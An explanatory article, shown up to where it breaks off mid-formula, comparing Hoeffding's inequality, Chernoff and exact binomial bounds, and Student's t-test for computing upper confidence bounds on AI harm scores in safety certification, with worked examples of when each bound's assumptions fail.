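# Hoeffding bounds and t-tests for certifying safety scores: what each assumes and what happens when the assumption fails

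## What does a high-confidence upper bound on a score certify?

A safety certificate for an AI system is a claim that the system's harm, on an agreed measure, stays below an agreed limit. Developers and auditors usually support the claim by running the system on a sample of inputs, giving each output a score that rises with its harmfulness, and computing an upper bound on the average score over all the inputs of interest. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying text generated by language models, gives a certificate of the usual form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk does not exceed the computed bound. The user picks δ, often 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t-test are two classic tools for computing such a bound, and they rest on different assumptions about the scores. With either tool, the phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" is easy to misread.

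### Scores and their mean

A *verification score* is the number a tester assigns to one output or run, with higher numbers meaning more harm. The simplest score is a verdict, which is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses verdicts, so the average score is the probability of a harmful output. Other evaluations rate outputs on a fixed scale. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a judge model rates the danger of each answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers divide each rating by 100 and average over the coherent answers.

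Scores can also come from a learned cost model. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, trained one on pairs of answers labeled to show which was more harmful. The training objective depends only on the difference between the two costs, so it doesn't limit how high or low either cost can be. Unlike a verdict or a rating, a raw cost is therefore not certain to lie in a known interval. That certainty is called *almost-sure boundedness*.

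A certificate covers the average of the score the tester chose, and it may not tightly constrain other summaries of the same behavior. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) summarizes 800 responses, 100 to each of eight questions, by both their mean alignment rating from 0 to 100 and the share rated below 30, the misalignment rate. High ratings are good here, so a tester would subtract them from 100 to get a verification score. If one model's answers all rate 50, and another's rate 10 half the time and 90 the other half, the two models have the same mean rating, but their misalignment rates are 0% and 50%.

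That average, taken over the whole test distribution, is the *true mean*, μ. Nobody can compute it by listing every possible output. As *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* points out, the number of possible outputs is the size of the model's vocabulary raised to the power of the output length. With 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) and answers of only 20 tokens, that is already about 10⁹⁴. So the tester draws n scores X₁, …, Xₙ and works with two summaries of them, the *sample mean* and the *sample standard deviation*:

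X̄ = (X₁ + … + Xₙ) / n

s = √[ ((X₁ − X̄)² + … + (Xₙ − X̄)²) / (n − 1) ]

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, known as Bessel's correction, compensates for measuring the spread around the sample's own mean, which is generally closer to the data than the true mean is.

The standard theory also assumes that the scores are *independent and identically distributed*: every score comes from the same distribution, and knowing some of the scores gives no information about the rest. A tester meets both conditions by picking each prompt at random from a fixed pool, with replacement, and running the system afresh each time. The certificate then applies only to that pool. If users later send prompts of another kind, μ may change, and the old bound does not apply to the new value.

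### A random bound on a fixed mean

An *upper confidence bound*, U, is a number that the tester computes from the sample using a rule they fixed beforehand. The rule is supposed to give U ≥ μ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the *nominal error rate*, the largest probability of a wrong bound that the user has agreed to accept. The actual probability that U ≥ μ is the rule's *coverage*, and the probability that U < μ is its *miss rate*.

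In these definitions, U is random and μ is fixed. A second tester with a fresh sample would get a different X̄ and s, and so a different U, but μ would be the same. *What are confidence intervals?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, explains that at a 95% confidence level, about 95% of the intervals computed from many repeated samples of one population would contain the true value. The handbook also covers one-sided bounds, which are what a certificate needs, since it doesn't have to rule out that the system is less harmful than estimated.

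The user chooses δ, but the actual miss rate depends on the rule, the sample size and the distribution of the scores. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* emphasizes that the 95% describes long-run coverage only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. A rule has *guaranteed coverage* for a stated class of distributions if its coverage is at least 1 − δ at every sample size and for every distribution in the class. The class could be all distributions on [0, 1], or the much narrower class of all normal distributions.

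Once the tester has computed a bound, say U = 0.2, either μ is at most 0.2 or it isn't, and the confidence level is not the probability that it is. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, distinguish the procedure, which has a coverage probability, from the particular interval it produces, which doesn't. They illustrate this with a deliberately silly procedure. A similar one for harm scores in [0, 1] ignores the data and reports U = 1 with probability 0.95 and U = −1 otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 95% for every possible distribution, yet because μ must lie in [0, 1], anyone who sees the reported bound knows whether it is correct.

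### The safety test

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019, built a general framework for machine learning on bounds of this kind. An earlier version had appeared as a preprint, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. They named the framework *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function g, which measures undesirable behavior and is positive when the behavior is unacceptable, along with a value of δ. An algorithm a that receives random data D and returns a solution a(D) is Seldonian if

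Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a harm score with an agreed threshold τ, g is μ − τ. The constraint applies to the algorithm, not to any one solution. As Thomas and colleagues explain in their supplement, a particular solution is either safe or unsafe, so the probability that it is safe can only be 0 or 1. Probabilities between those values make sense only for the algorithm, because its output varies with the data.

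The usual design has four steps, which UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* sets out as a tutorial:

1. Split the data into candidate data, D₁, and safety data, D₂. In their regression example, Thomas and colleagues put 20% into D₁ and 80% into D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose one candidate system. The search looks for candidates that perform well and seem likely to pass the later test. Because such predictions tend to be too hopeful, the tutorial doubles the margin at this stage.
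3. Score the candidate on D₂ and compute the upper confidence bound U.
4. Approve the candidate if U ≤ τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Steps 3 and 4 make up the *safety test*. Any search method can produce the candidate, provided it never uses D₂. A search that used D₂ could pick a candidate whose scores on D₂ happened to be low, and the bound would then be too low.

"No Solution Found" means that the data did not support approving the candidate at the chosen δ, not that the candidate is unsafe. The usual response is to keep the existing system. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit problems that require a decision but have no such fallback. The same test works for language models, and Chittepu and colleagues built their method, HC-RLHF, around it.

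### From coverage to certificate

A short argument turns a bound with miss rate at most δ into a safety guarantee. Hold D₁ fixed, so that the candidate is fixed too and has some definite true mean μ. If μ ≤ τ, the candidate is safe, and neither verdict can be an unsafe approval. If μ > τ, the candidate is unsafe, and the test approves it only when U ≤ τ. But then U ≤ τ < μ, so the bound has missed. Since D₂ is independent of D₁, this happens with probability at most δ. The same holds for every possible D₁, and averaging over them gives

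Pr(the procedure approves an unsafe system) ≤ δ × Pr(the candidate is unsafe) ≤ δ.

Chittepu and colleagues prove the guarantee for HC-RLHF by essentially this route.

The argument depends only on the miss rate, not on the formula for U, so any shortfall in coverage raises the certified limit on wrongful approval by the same amount. If a rule advertised at δ = 0.05 misses 12% of the time, the proof supports a limit of only 12%. The probability of wrongful approval comes close to the full miss rate when a system's true mean is barely above τ, because almost every miss then puts U below τ. Systems far above τ are less likely to be wrongly approved, because the bound would have to miss by a wide margin.

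The proof limits the chance that the whole procedure, from drawing the data to issuing the verdict, approves an unsafe system, but it does not limit the share of approved systems that are unsafe. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 systems at δ = 0.05. The unsafe ones are all just above the threshold and pass 5% of the time, while the safe ones pass half the time.

| | Mostly unsafe pool | Mostly safe pool |
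|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems tested | 900 | 100 |
| Unsafe systems approved | 45 | 5 |
| Safe systems tested | 100 | 900 |
| Safe systems approved | 50 | 450 |
| Unsafe share of approved systems | 47% | 1.1% |

The test is equally valid in both pools. If every submitted system were unsafe, every approved system would be unsafe, and the guarantee would still hold. The sample alone is not enough to calculate how likely an approved system is to be safe, because that also depends on the mix of systems in the pool before testing, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior.

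Morey and colleagues recount that critics raised much the same complaint when Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals. Neyman replied that the theory provides a rule for acting, with a known long-run error rate, rather than a guide to what to believe. Such a rule is awkward for a scientist who wants to learn from one experiment. It better suits a regulator or company with a standing approval policy, although even they will want to know about the particular system they are assessing.

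### Two ways to go wrong

A safety test will needlessly reject safe systems if its bound is loose, meaning that it usually lies far above μ, and will approve unsafe systems more often than the user agreed to if its bound has too little coverage. High coverage is not enough to make a bound useful. For scores in [0, 1], a rule that always reports 1 has perfect coverage but approves no system at a threshold below 1. Thomas and colleagues note that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is trivially Seldonian, and that the designer's job is to find a Seldonian algorithm that returns it less often.

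Approving an unsafe system is also harder to notice than failing a safe one. A developer whose safe system fails sees the result immediately and can collect more data, but an unsafe approval looks the same as a correct one until the harm appears.

In a diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a metabolic simulator to adjust the rule that sets a patient's insulin dose before meals, with the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common. Across 200 trials, a standard algorithm often chose rules that made it more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. Their algorithm never chose such a rule, but it kept the original rule until it had between one and five months of data.

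Thomas and colleagues warn that bounds such as Hoeffding's can require an impractical amount of data. They therefore allow a weaker class of *quasi-Seldonian* algorithms, which rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that a sample mean is exactly normally distributed. Algorithms that use the t-test belong to this class. Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly. They object to calling a t-test algorithm fully Seldonian on the grounds that it applies only to normal data, because real data will be only approximately normal.

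### Skewness and two running examples

The departure from normality that matters most for harm scores is usually *skewness*, the average cubed distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation σ:

skewness = E[(X − μ)³] / σ³

Cubing each distance from the mean keeps its sign and magnifies large distances, so the skewness is positive when rare values lie far above the mean. Any symmetric distribution with a finite third moment, including the normal, has skewness 0. For a pass-or-fail score with failure rate p, the skewness is (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5 and about 9.8 at p = 0.01. A system that nearly always behaves well but occasionally does serious harm has scores skewed in this way.

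Two small data sets illustrate how the bounds compare. In *example A*, a tester has 100 scores in [0, 1] with a bell-shaped histogram, a sample mean of 0.30 and a sample standard deviation of 0.10, and sets δ = 0.05. Both classic bounds look usable because the range is known and the histogram has no obvious skew.

In *example B*, the tester has 100 pass-or-fail scores, again with δ = 0.05, and all of them are 0, so the sample mean and sample standard deviation are both 0. The system's true failure rate is 1%, but the tester can't know this. The sample is not unusual, since a system with that failure rate passes all of 100 independent tests about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the agreed threshold is a failure rate of 0.5%, the system is unsafe, and the safety test will reject it only if the bound computed from the 100 zeros is above 0.005.

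## What does Hoeffding's inequality assume, and what bound does it give?

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a limit on how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For n scores in a known range [a, b], his inequality gives the upper confidence bound

U = X̄ + (b − a) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The second term is the *margin*, the distance between the sample mean and the bound. It depends on the range, the sample size and δ, but not on the scores or their standard deviation, so a tester can calculate it before running any tests.

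### What the scores must satisfy

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the scores are independent and almost surely bounded. Chittepu and colleagues, who give this bound as an alternative to the t-test, write the second condition as Pr(Z ∈ [a, b]) = 1, so a range that contains the scores of only 99.9% of outputs does not satisfy it.

The tester must also fix a and b before seeing the data. In example B, all 100 observed scores are 0. A tester who set a and b to the smallest and largest observed scores would get a margin of 0 and certify a failure rate of 0, when the true rate is 1%.

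Independence matters because the formula's margin shrinks as n grows, even if the added scores carry no new information. Suppose a tester scored 10 outputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and entered each score ten times. At δ = 0.05 the formula would give a margin of 0.122, based on n = 100, but the data support only the n = 10 margin of 0.387.

The inequality needs no condition on the shape, symmetry or variance of the distribution, and it holds at every sample size. The bound therefore has guaranteed coverage for every distribution on [a, b]. The scores can also have different distributions. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012), in *Concentration inequalities*, state the theorem for independent variables that each have their own range, and the bound then applies to the average of their means.

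Hoeffding also showed that the same bound holds under some kinds of dependence. It holds for a random sample drawn without replacement from a finite population, so a tester who never repeats a prompt can still use it. It also holds if earlier scores influence later ones, provided that the expected value of each new score, given all the earlier ones, is still μ.

### Why the bound holds

The bound misses when the sample mean falls more than the margin, ε, below the true mean. Let Yᵢ = μ − Xᵢ be the amount by which score i falls short of μ. Each Yᵢ has mean 0 and lies in an interval of width b − a, and a miss means that Y₁ + … + Yₙ is greater than nε.

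The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which applies to any quantity W that is never negative: Pr(W ≥ w) ≤ E[W] / w for every w > 0. If the average of W is 1, for instance, W can reach 10 at most a tenth of the time. Taking W to be the exponential of λ(Y₁ + … + Yₙ), where λ is any positive number, gives

Pr(miss) ≤ e^(−λnε) · E[ e^(λ(Y₁ + … + Yₙ)) ].

The exponential turns a sum into a product, and for independent variables the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. The right-hand side therefore equals

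e^(−λnε) · E[e^(λY₁)] · … · E[e^(λYₙ)].

The exponential also grows quickly, which gives a tighter bound when δ is small. Chebyshev's inequality instead applies Markov's inequality to the squared deviation. For 100 scores in [0, 1], Chebyshev's margin is 0.224 at δ = 0.05 and a useless 1.58 at δ = 0.001, while Hoeffding's margins are 0.122 and 0.186.

The next step needs a limit on each factor E[e^(λY)], and *Hoeffding's lemma* supplies it. If Y has mean 0 and lies in an interval of width b − a, then for every λ

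E[e^(λY)] ≤ exp( λ²(b − a)² / 8 ).

A variable Y with mean 0 is *sub-Gaussian* with variance proxy v if E[e^(λY)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every real λ. The right-hand side equals E[e^(λY)] when Y is normal with mean 0 and variance v, so a sub-Gaussian variable has tails no heavier, in this sense, than that normal distribution. By Hoeffding's lemma, a mean-0 variable bounded in [a, b] is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy (b − a)²/4.

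Boucheron and colleagues prove the lemma by bounding a variance. Every point of an interval of width b − a is within (b − a)/2 of the midpoint, so any distribution on the interval has variance at most (b − a)²/4. Let ψ(λ) = ln E[e^(λY)]. At λ = 0, ψ is 0, and its slope is the mean of Y, which is also 0. The second derivative ψ″(λ) is the variance Y would have if the probability of each value y were multiplied by e^(λy) and the total rescaled to 1. This reweighting keeps all the probability inside the interval, so ψ″(λ) is also at most (b − a)²/4. Integrating twice from 0 gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8, which proves the lemma.

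The proof uses the range only in the lemma, which requires the range to hold with probability one. If Y could take a value far outside the interval, even very rarely, the factor e^(λy) could give that value enough weight to push the variance past the limit. A tester who could show another way that the scores, measured from their mean, are sub-Gaussian with a known variance proxy v would not need a range. The rest of the proof would then give a margin of √(2v ln(1/δ)/n).

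Putting the lemma into the product gives

Pr(miss) ≤ exp( −λnε + nλ²(b − a)²/8 ).

This holds for every positive λ, so the proof can use whichever value makes the right-hand side smallest. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives λ = 4ε/(b − a)², and then

Pr(miss) ≤ exp( −2nε² / (b − a)² ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin in the formula for U.

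### Margins and sample sizes

For scores in [0, 1] and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/(2n)), which is 0.122 at n = 100 and 0.039 at n = 1,000. The bound is 0.30 + 0.122 = 0.422 in example A and 0 + 0.122 = 0.122 in example B. The bound in example B is far above the agreed threshold of 0.005, so the safety test correctly rejects the unsafe system.

It would also have rejected a perfect one. With 100 scores the bound cannot be lower than 0.122, even if every score is 0, so a sample of that size can never certify a threshold below 0.122. To find out how much data a given margin needs, solve for n:

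n ≥ (b − a)² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

| Margin ε | Scores needed, range 1 | Scores needed, range 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 150 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 600 | 2,397 |
| 0.01 | 14,979 | 59,915 |

Doubling the stated range or halving the margin quadruples the required sample. Changing the units has no effect, because dividing every rating by 100, for example, also divides the range, the threshold and the margin by 100. But if the scores never exceed 1 and a tester who is unsure of the maximum states [0, 2] to be safe, the test needs four times as much data as it would with [0, 1]. Stating too narrow a range is worse, because it can void the guarantee.

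Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the permitted error rate 50 times smaller but requires only 2.3 times as many scores, because the number of scores required is proportional to ln(1/δ).

### Where the looseness comes from

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.122 in example A. If the scores were normal with a known standard deviation of 0.10, a margin of about 0.016 would be enough. Hoeffding's margin is about 7.4 times as wide, for two reasons.

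Most of the gap comes from the variance. The bound has to hold for every distribution on [0, 1], so it allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4. Only a score that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half has that variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores in example A appear to have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the margin is five times as wide as it needs to be. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the tester needs 25 times as many scores to make up for this. Boucheron and colleagues note that the true variance can be much smaller than this maximum, and that sharper inequalities are needed when it is.

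The remaining factor of about 1.5 comes from the exponential method and is present even when the variance is 1/4. Take 100 fair coin flips, scored 0 or 1. Hoeffding's bound misses only if there are 37 ones or fewer, which has probability 0.6%, although the user was willing to accept 5%. With many flips the sample mean is close to normal, and a 5% miss rate requires a margin of only 1.64 standard deviations of the sample mean, while Hoeffding's formula uses √(2 ln 20), or 2.45. The excess shrinks as δ does. At δ = 0.001, the two multiples are 3.09 and 3.72.

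Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, traces this loss to the first step of the proof. The probability of a miss is the expected value of a step function that is 1 when the bound misses and 0 otherwise. Markov's inequality replaces this function with an exponential curve that lies above it almost everywhere, and the gap between the two loosens the bound. Talagrand (1995), in *The missing factor in Hoeffding's inequalities*, recovered much of the loss with a correction of roughly one over the number of standard deviations between the sample mean and the true mean. He did not work out a constant in the result, so a tester cannot compute a certificate from it. Pelekis, Ramon and Wang (2015), in *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method*, later proved a correction with explicit constants, though it is probably weaker than Talagrand's.

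### How loose the bound is when failures are rare

Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a tighter inequality for scores in [0, 1], and the familiar formula is a simplification of it. Loper and Regier (2025), in *A new tail bound for the sum of bounded independent random variables*, call the tighter version "less well-known". Used as an upper confidence bound, it often goes by the name *Chernoff bound*. It is the largest y in [0, 1] for which

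d(X̄, y) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n, where d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln( (1 − x)/(1 − y) ).

The relative entropy d(x, y) measures how unusual a sample mean of x would be if the scores were 0-or-1 verdicts with failure rate y. The Chernoff bound also holds for any other scores in [0, 1], because among all such scores with a given mean, 0-or-1 verdicts have the largest E[e^(λX)]. It is never looser than Hoeffding's bound, because d(x, y) is always at least 2(x − y)². Replacing d with 2(x − y)² gives Hoeffding's margin exactly.

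Pelekis and colleagues describe the familiar formula as "slightly looser", which is fair when the mean is near the middle of the range. For 100 scores with a sample mean of 0.5, the Chernoff bound is 0.621 and Hoeffding's is 0.622. The difference is large when the mean is near 0, where a safety tester hopes to find it.

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) compared the two bounds in this setting. They proposed a statistical test of whether a system understands a subject, which requires, among other things, that the system almost never give a "ridiculous" answer. Their formula for Hoeffding's bound leaves out the 2 under the square root, which makes its margins 41% too wide, so the Hoeffding columns below use the correct formula. The Chernoff columns are their published values, all at δ = 0.05.

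| Answers tested | Hoeffding, 0 failures | Chernoff, 0 failures | Hoeffding, 3 failures | Chernoff, 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.0295 | 0.152 | 0.0913 |
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.00299 | 0.0417 | 0.00940 |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.000300 | 0.0125 | 0.000943 |

With no failures, ten times as much data makes the Chernoff bound about ten times smaller but Hoeffding's only about three times smaller. This is because a pass-or-fail score with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 0. The Chernoff bound accounts for this, while Hoeffding's formula always allows for a variance of 1/4, the largest possible.

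The choice between the Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds can decide whether a test is affordable. Leyton-Brown and Shoham wanted to show that the rate of ridiculous answers was below 0.00052. If none appears, the Chernoff bound requires about 5,800 samples. They put Hoeffding's requirement at over ten million, but restoring the missing factor of 2 reduces it to about 5.5 million. At $10 per human judgment, which is within the range they report, the test would cost about $58,000 with the Chernoff bound and $55 million with Hoeffding's. For the threshold of 0.005 in example B, a system with no failures would need 598 tests to pass with the Chernoff bound and 59,915 with Hoeffding's.

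In example B, the Chernoff bound of 0.0295 is also the exact bound for pass-or-fail scores. A system with failure rate y passes 100 tests in a row with probability (1 − y)¹⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 at y = 0.0295. When some tests fail, the exponential method again gives a looser bound than the exact one. With 3 failures in 100 tests, the exact binomial bound, known as Clopper–Pearson, is 0.076, compared with 0.091 for Chernoff and 0.152 for Hoeffding. *COIN* (2025), a method that lets a model answer selectively while limiting its error rate, includes proofs for both the Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson bounds.

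For scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, not just 0 or 1, Bentkus proved that the probability of a large deviation is at most e (about 2.72) times the corresponding binomial probability. *C-SafeGen* uses the smaller of this limit and the one used to derive the Chernoff bound.

The Chernoff bound is only slightly tighter than Hoeffding's for example A, at 0.418 instead of 0.422. Scores in [0, 1] with a mean of 0.30 can have a variance of at most 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is only slightly less than 1/4, while the observed variance is 0.01. To use such a small variance, a bound has to estimate it from the scores, as the t-test does.

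## What does the t-test assume about the scores?

Student's t-test gives the upper confidence bound

U = X̄ + t(1 − δ, n − 1) · s / √n.

The multiplier t(1 − δ, n − 1) is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, the value that a variable with this distribution stays below with probability 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05 the multiplier is 1.83 for 10 scores and 1.66 for 100, and it approaches the normal quantile, 1.645, as n grows. Unlike Hoeffding's bound, the t-test bound does not use the range of the scores. In example A it is 0.30 + 1.66 × 0.10/10 = 0.317, well below Hoeffding's 0.422. To get this tighter bound, the t-test assumes that the scores are independent draws from a single normal distribution.

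### Why the bound is exact for normal scores

William Sealy Gosset published the method in 1908 under the pen name Student, in *The Probable Error of a Mean*. He objected to the usual practice of treating the sample standard deviation s as if it were the true standard deviation σ, because s is uncertain when there are few observations and the conclusions "may become altogether misleading". For 10 normally distributed scores, a nominal 5% bound that used the normal critical value of 1.645 instead of the t value of 1.83 would miss the true mean 6.7% of the time.

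The remedy is to work out the distribution of the t statistic,

T = (X̄ − μ) / (s / √n).

The bound fails exactly when T is below −t(1 − δ, n − 1). If T follows Student's t distribution, which is symmetric about 0, this happens with probability δ.

To see that it does for normal scores, standardize each score as Zᵢ = (Xᵢ − μ)/σ and treat Z₁, …, Zₙ as the coordinates of a point in n dimensions. The joint density of independent standard normal variables depends only on the point's distance from the origin, so rotating the axes changes nothing: the new coordinates W₁, …, Wₙ are again independent standard normal variables. Choose the rotation so that the first axis points along the direction in which all the scores are equal. Then

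W₁ = √n (X̄ − μ) / σ and W₂² + … + Wₙ² = (n − 1)s² / σ².

The sample mean depends only on W₁ and the sample variance only on the other coordinates, so the two are independent. A sum Q of n − 1 independent squared standard normal variables has, by definition, a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. T equals W₁ / √(Q/(n − 1)), and its distribution does not depend on the unknown μ or σ. The miss rate is therefore exactly δ for every normal distribution and every n ≥ 2.

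Student's own argument was less complete, and Ronald Fisher later supplied the geometric one. Student calculated the first four moments of s² and found a curve that fitted them. He assumed the match was exact but admitted he had no "actual proof". He also showed only that s² and the squared error of the mean are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence. To check the result, he wrote the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on cards, shuffled them and dealt out 750 samples of four. The ratios of error to standard deviation closely fitted his curve.

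The sample mean X̄ and sample variance s² are independent only if the scores are normal. For other scores with a finite third moment, the covariance of X̄ and s² is the skewness times σ³/n. This is zero if the scores are symmetric, but X̄ and s² are still dependent. If the skewness is positive, samples with a low mean also tend to have a low s, so the margin tends to be narrow when a wide one is needed to reach the true mean.

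Student thought that a sample mean far from μ would tend to come with a larger s, and that the two errors would partly cancel. That is plausible when extreme values occur on both sides of μ. But a certificate fails only when the sample mean is too low, and when scores are positively skewed, samples with a low mean tend to have a small s. Student warned that his results were not strictly applicable to populations known not to be normal, though he thought the departure would have to be "very extreme" to cause serious error.

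### A normal mean requires normal scores

Papers often say the t-test requires only that the sample mean be normal, which sounds weaker than requiring the individual scores to be normal. Chittepu and colleagues state the test this way and appeal to the central limit theorem for large samples, but their safety theorem formally assumes that the individual scores are normal. The theorem may therefore seem to assume more than it needs, as if a normal mean would be enough.

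A normal sample mean would be enough, but the mean of independent scores is exactly normal only if every score is normal. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, then each of them is normal, counting a constant as a normal variable with variance 0. The sum of n independent scores is X₁ plus the sum of the rest, so if the sample mean is exactly normal, X₁ must be normal too. The same argument applies to every other score.

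The proof uses the characteristic function, E[e^(iuX)], which determines a variable's distribution. If X + Y is normal, X must have tails nearly as light as a normal variable's, so its characteristic function extends to all complex values of u and grows no faster than the exponential of a quadratic. It also has no zeros, because its product with Y's characteristic function is that of a normal variable, which is never zero. A function with these properties must be the exponential of a quadratic. Among characteristic functions, only those of normal variables have that form.

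The central limit theorem gives an approximation instead. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains for language-model evaluations, the distribution of √n(X̄ − μ) approaches a normal distribution with variance σ² as n grows, for any score distribution with finite σ². Substituting s for σ does not change the limit. *The Berry-Esseen Bound for High-dimensional Self-normalized Sums* (Chang, Takatsu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 result that gives the exact condition under which a statistic closely related to the t statistic becomes normal in the limit. Every non-constant bounded score satisfies this condition, so for any one fixed distribution of such scores, the coverage of the t bound tends to 1 − δ.

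A limit gives no error bound at any particular n, such as n = 100. How large n must be for a good approximation depends on the distribution, which the tester doesn't know. In *Can we have it all?*, Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025) distinguish guaranteed coverage from coverage that only approaches the nominal level for each distribution as n grows. They describe Student's interval for normal data as one of the very particular cases in which coverage equals the nominal level at every n.

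For pass-or-fail scores, Derumigny and colleagues prove that no method of constructing confidence sets has coverage that approaches the nominal level uniformly over all failure rates. For example, if the failure rate is far below 1/n, almost every sample consists entirely of passes, so a fixed rule almost always reports the same bound. Its coverage is then close to 0 or 1, not 95%. A rule with guaranteed coverage must have coverage close to 1 at such failure rates, while the t bound's coverage is close to 0.

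### Bounded scores are never exactly normal

A normal variable with positive variance has some probability of falling outside any finite interval. A non-constant score that always lies in [0, 1] therefore cannot be normal, so no such score satisfies the exact assumptions of both Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test. The average of such scores also lies in [0, 1], so it cannot be normal either, and proving this does not require Cramér's theorem.

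Scores from a learned cost model with no known range also cannot be exactly normal if the pool of prompts is finite, answers have a maximum length, and the cost model gives each output a fixed cost. Only finitely many scores are then possible, whereas a normal variable can take any real value.

The t-test is therefore always an approximation for scores of this kind, but it can be very good. A normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of example A would put only 0.13% of scores below 0 and practically none above 1. The sample mean has a standard error of 0.01, so it lies 30 standard errors above 0. The impossible values cause negligible error here. The accuracy of the approximation depends mainly on the shape of the distribution within its range, above all its skewness.

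In example B the approximation fails. X̄ and s are both 0, so the t bound is also 0 and the safety test approves the unsafe system at any threshold. With a true failure rate of 1%, the t statistic is −0.01 divided by zero, and *Nonuniform Berry-Esseen Bounds for Studentized U-Statistics* (Leung and Shao, 2023) treats this as minus infinity. Bowyer and colleagues point out that intervals based on the central limit theorem also have zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

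Student met the same problem in 1908. In three of his 750 samples of four men's heights, all four heights fell into the same one-inch group, which made the standard deviation zero and the ratio infinite. He blamed the coarse measurement and replaced each infinite value with the next largest. Finer measurement would have removed the ties, but a tester with pass-or-fail verdicts can do the same only if a finer score of the harm is available.

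### How much narrower the t margin is

With many scores, s is close to σ and the t multiplier at δ = 0.05 is close to 1.645. Dividing Hoeffding's margin by the t margin then gives

√(ln 20 / 2) / 1.645 × (b − a)/σ ≈ 0.74 × (b − a)/σ.

The standard deviation can be at most half the range, so Hoeffding's margin is at least 1.49 times as wide as the t-test's. Both margins shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so if Hoeffding's margin is k times as wide, Hoeffding's inequality needs k² times as much data to reach the same margin.

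| Standard deviation as a share of the range | Hoeffding margin ÷ t margin | Data needed with Hoeffding ÷ data needed with t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| 0.10 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 221 |
| 0.01 | 74 | 5,500 |

Example A corresponds to the third row. If the agreed threshold were 0.35, the system would pass under the t-test with its 100 scores but fail under Hoeffding's bound. A tester using Hoeffding's bound would need about 600 scores to approve it, assuming the sample mean stayed at 0.30.

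At δ = 0.001 the factor of 0.74 falls to 0.60, and the smallest possible ratio from 1.49 to 1.2.

### Error bounds at a given sample size

A *Berry–Esseen bound* limits the error of the normal approximation at a particular n, which the central limit theorem does not do. The simplest version assumes that the tester knows σ. It guarantees that for every x

| Pr( √n(X̄ − μ)/σ ≤ x ) − Φ(x) | ≤ C ρ / √n, where ρ = E|X − μ|³ / σ³.

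Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x, and C is a constant that works for all distributions. The quantity ρ is like the skewness but uses absolute distances from the mean, so deviations on opposite sides cannot cancel. It is never below 1. If the right-hand side is 0.03, a bound designed to miss 5% of the time misses at most 8%.

The Berry-Esseen bound holds at every sample size with C = 0.4690, but not with any C below about 0.4097. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves that 0.4097 is enough once n reaches 2⌈exp(10¹⁷)⌉, a number with more than 10¹⁶ digits. Schulz had already proved that it is enough at every n for pass-or-fail scores. Even if 0.4097 worked for all scores at every n, it would cut the data needed for a given error by only about a quarter.

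The t statistic is harder to handle because s also varies from sample to sample. Bentkus and Götze obtained an error bound proportional to 1/√n in 1996, and Shao later found one with an explicit constant, 25ρ/√n. Since ρ is at least 1, Shao's bound tells a tester nothing until n exceeds 625. Pinelis (2011), in *On the Berry–Esseen bound for the Student statistic*, reduced the constants considerably. With Z = (X − μ)/σ, one version of his limit is

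(1.96ρ₃ + 1.02ρ₄ + 0.52ρ₆) / √n,

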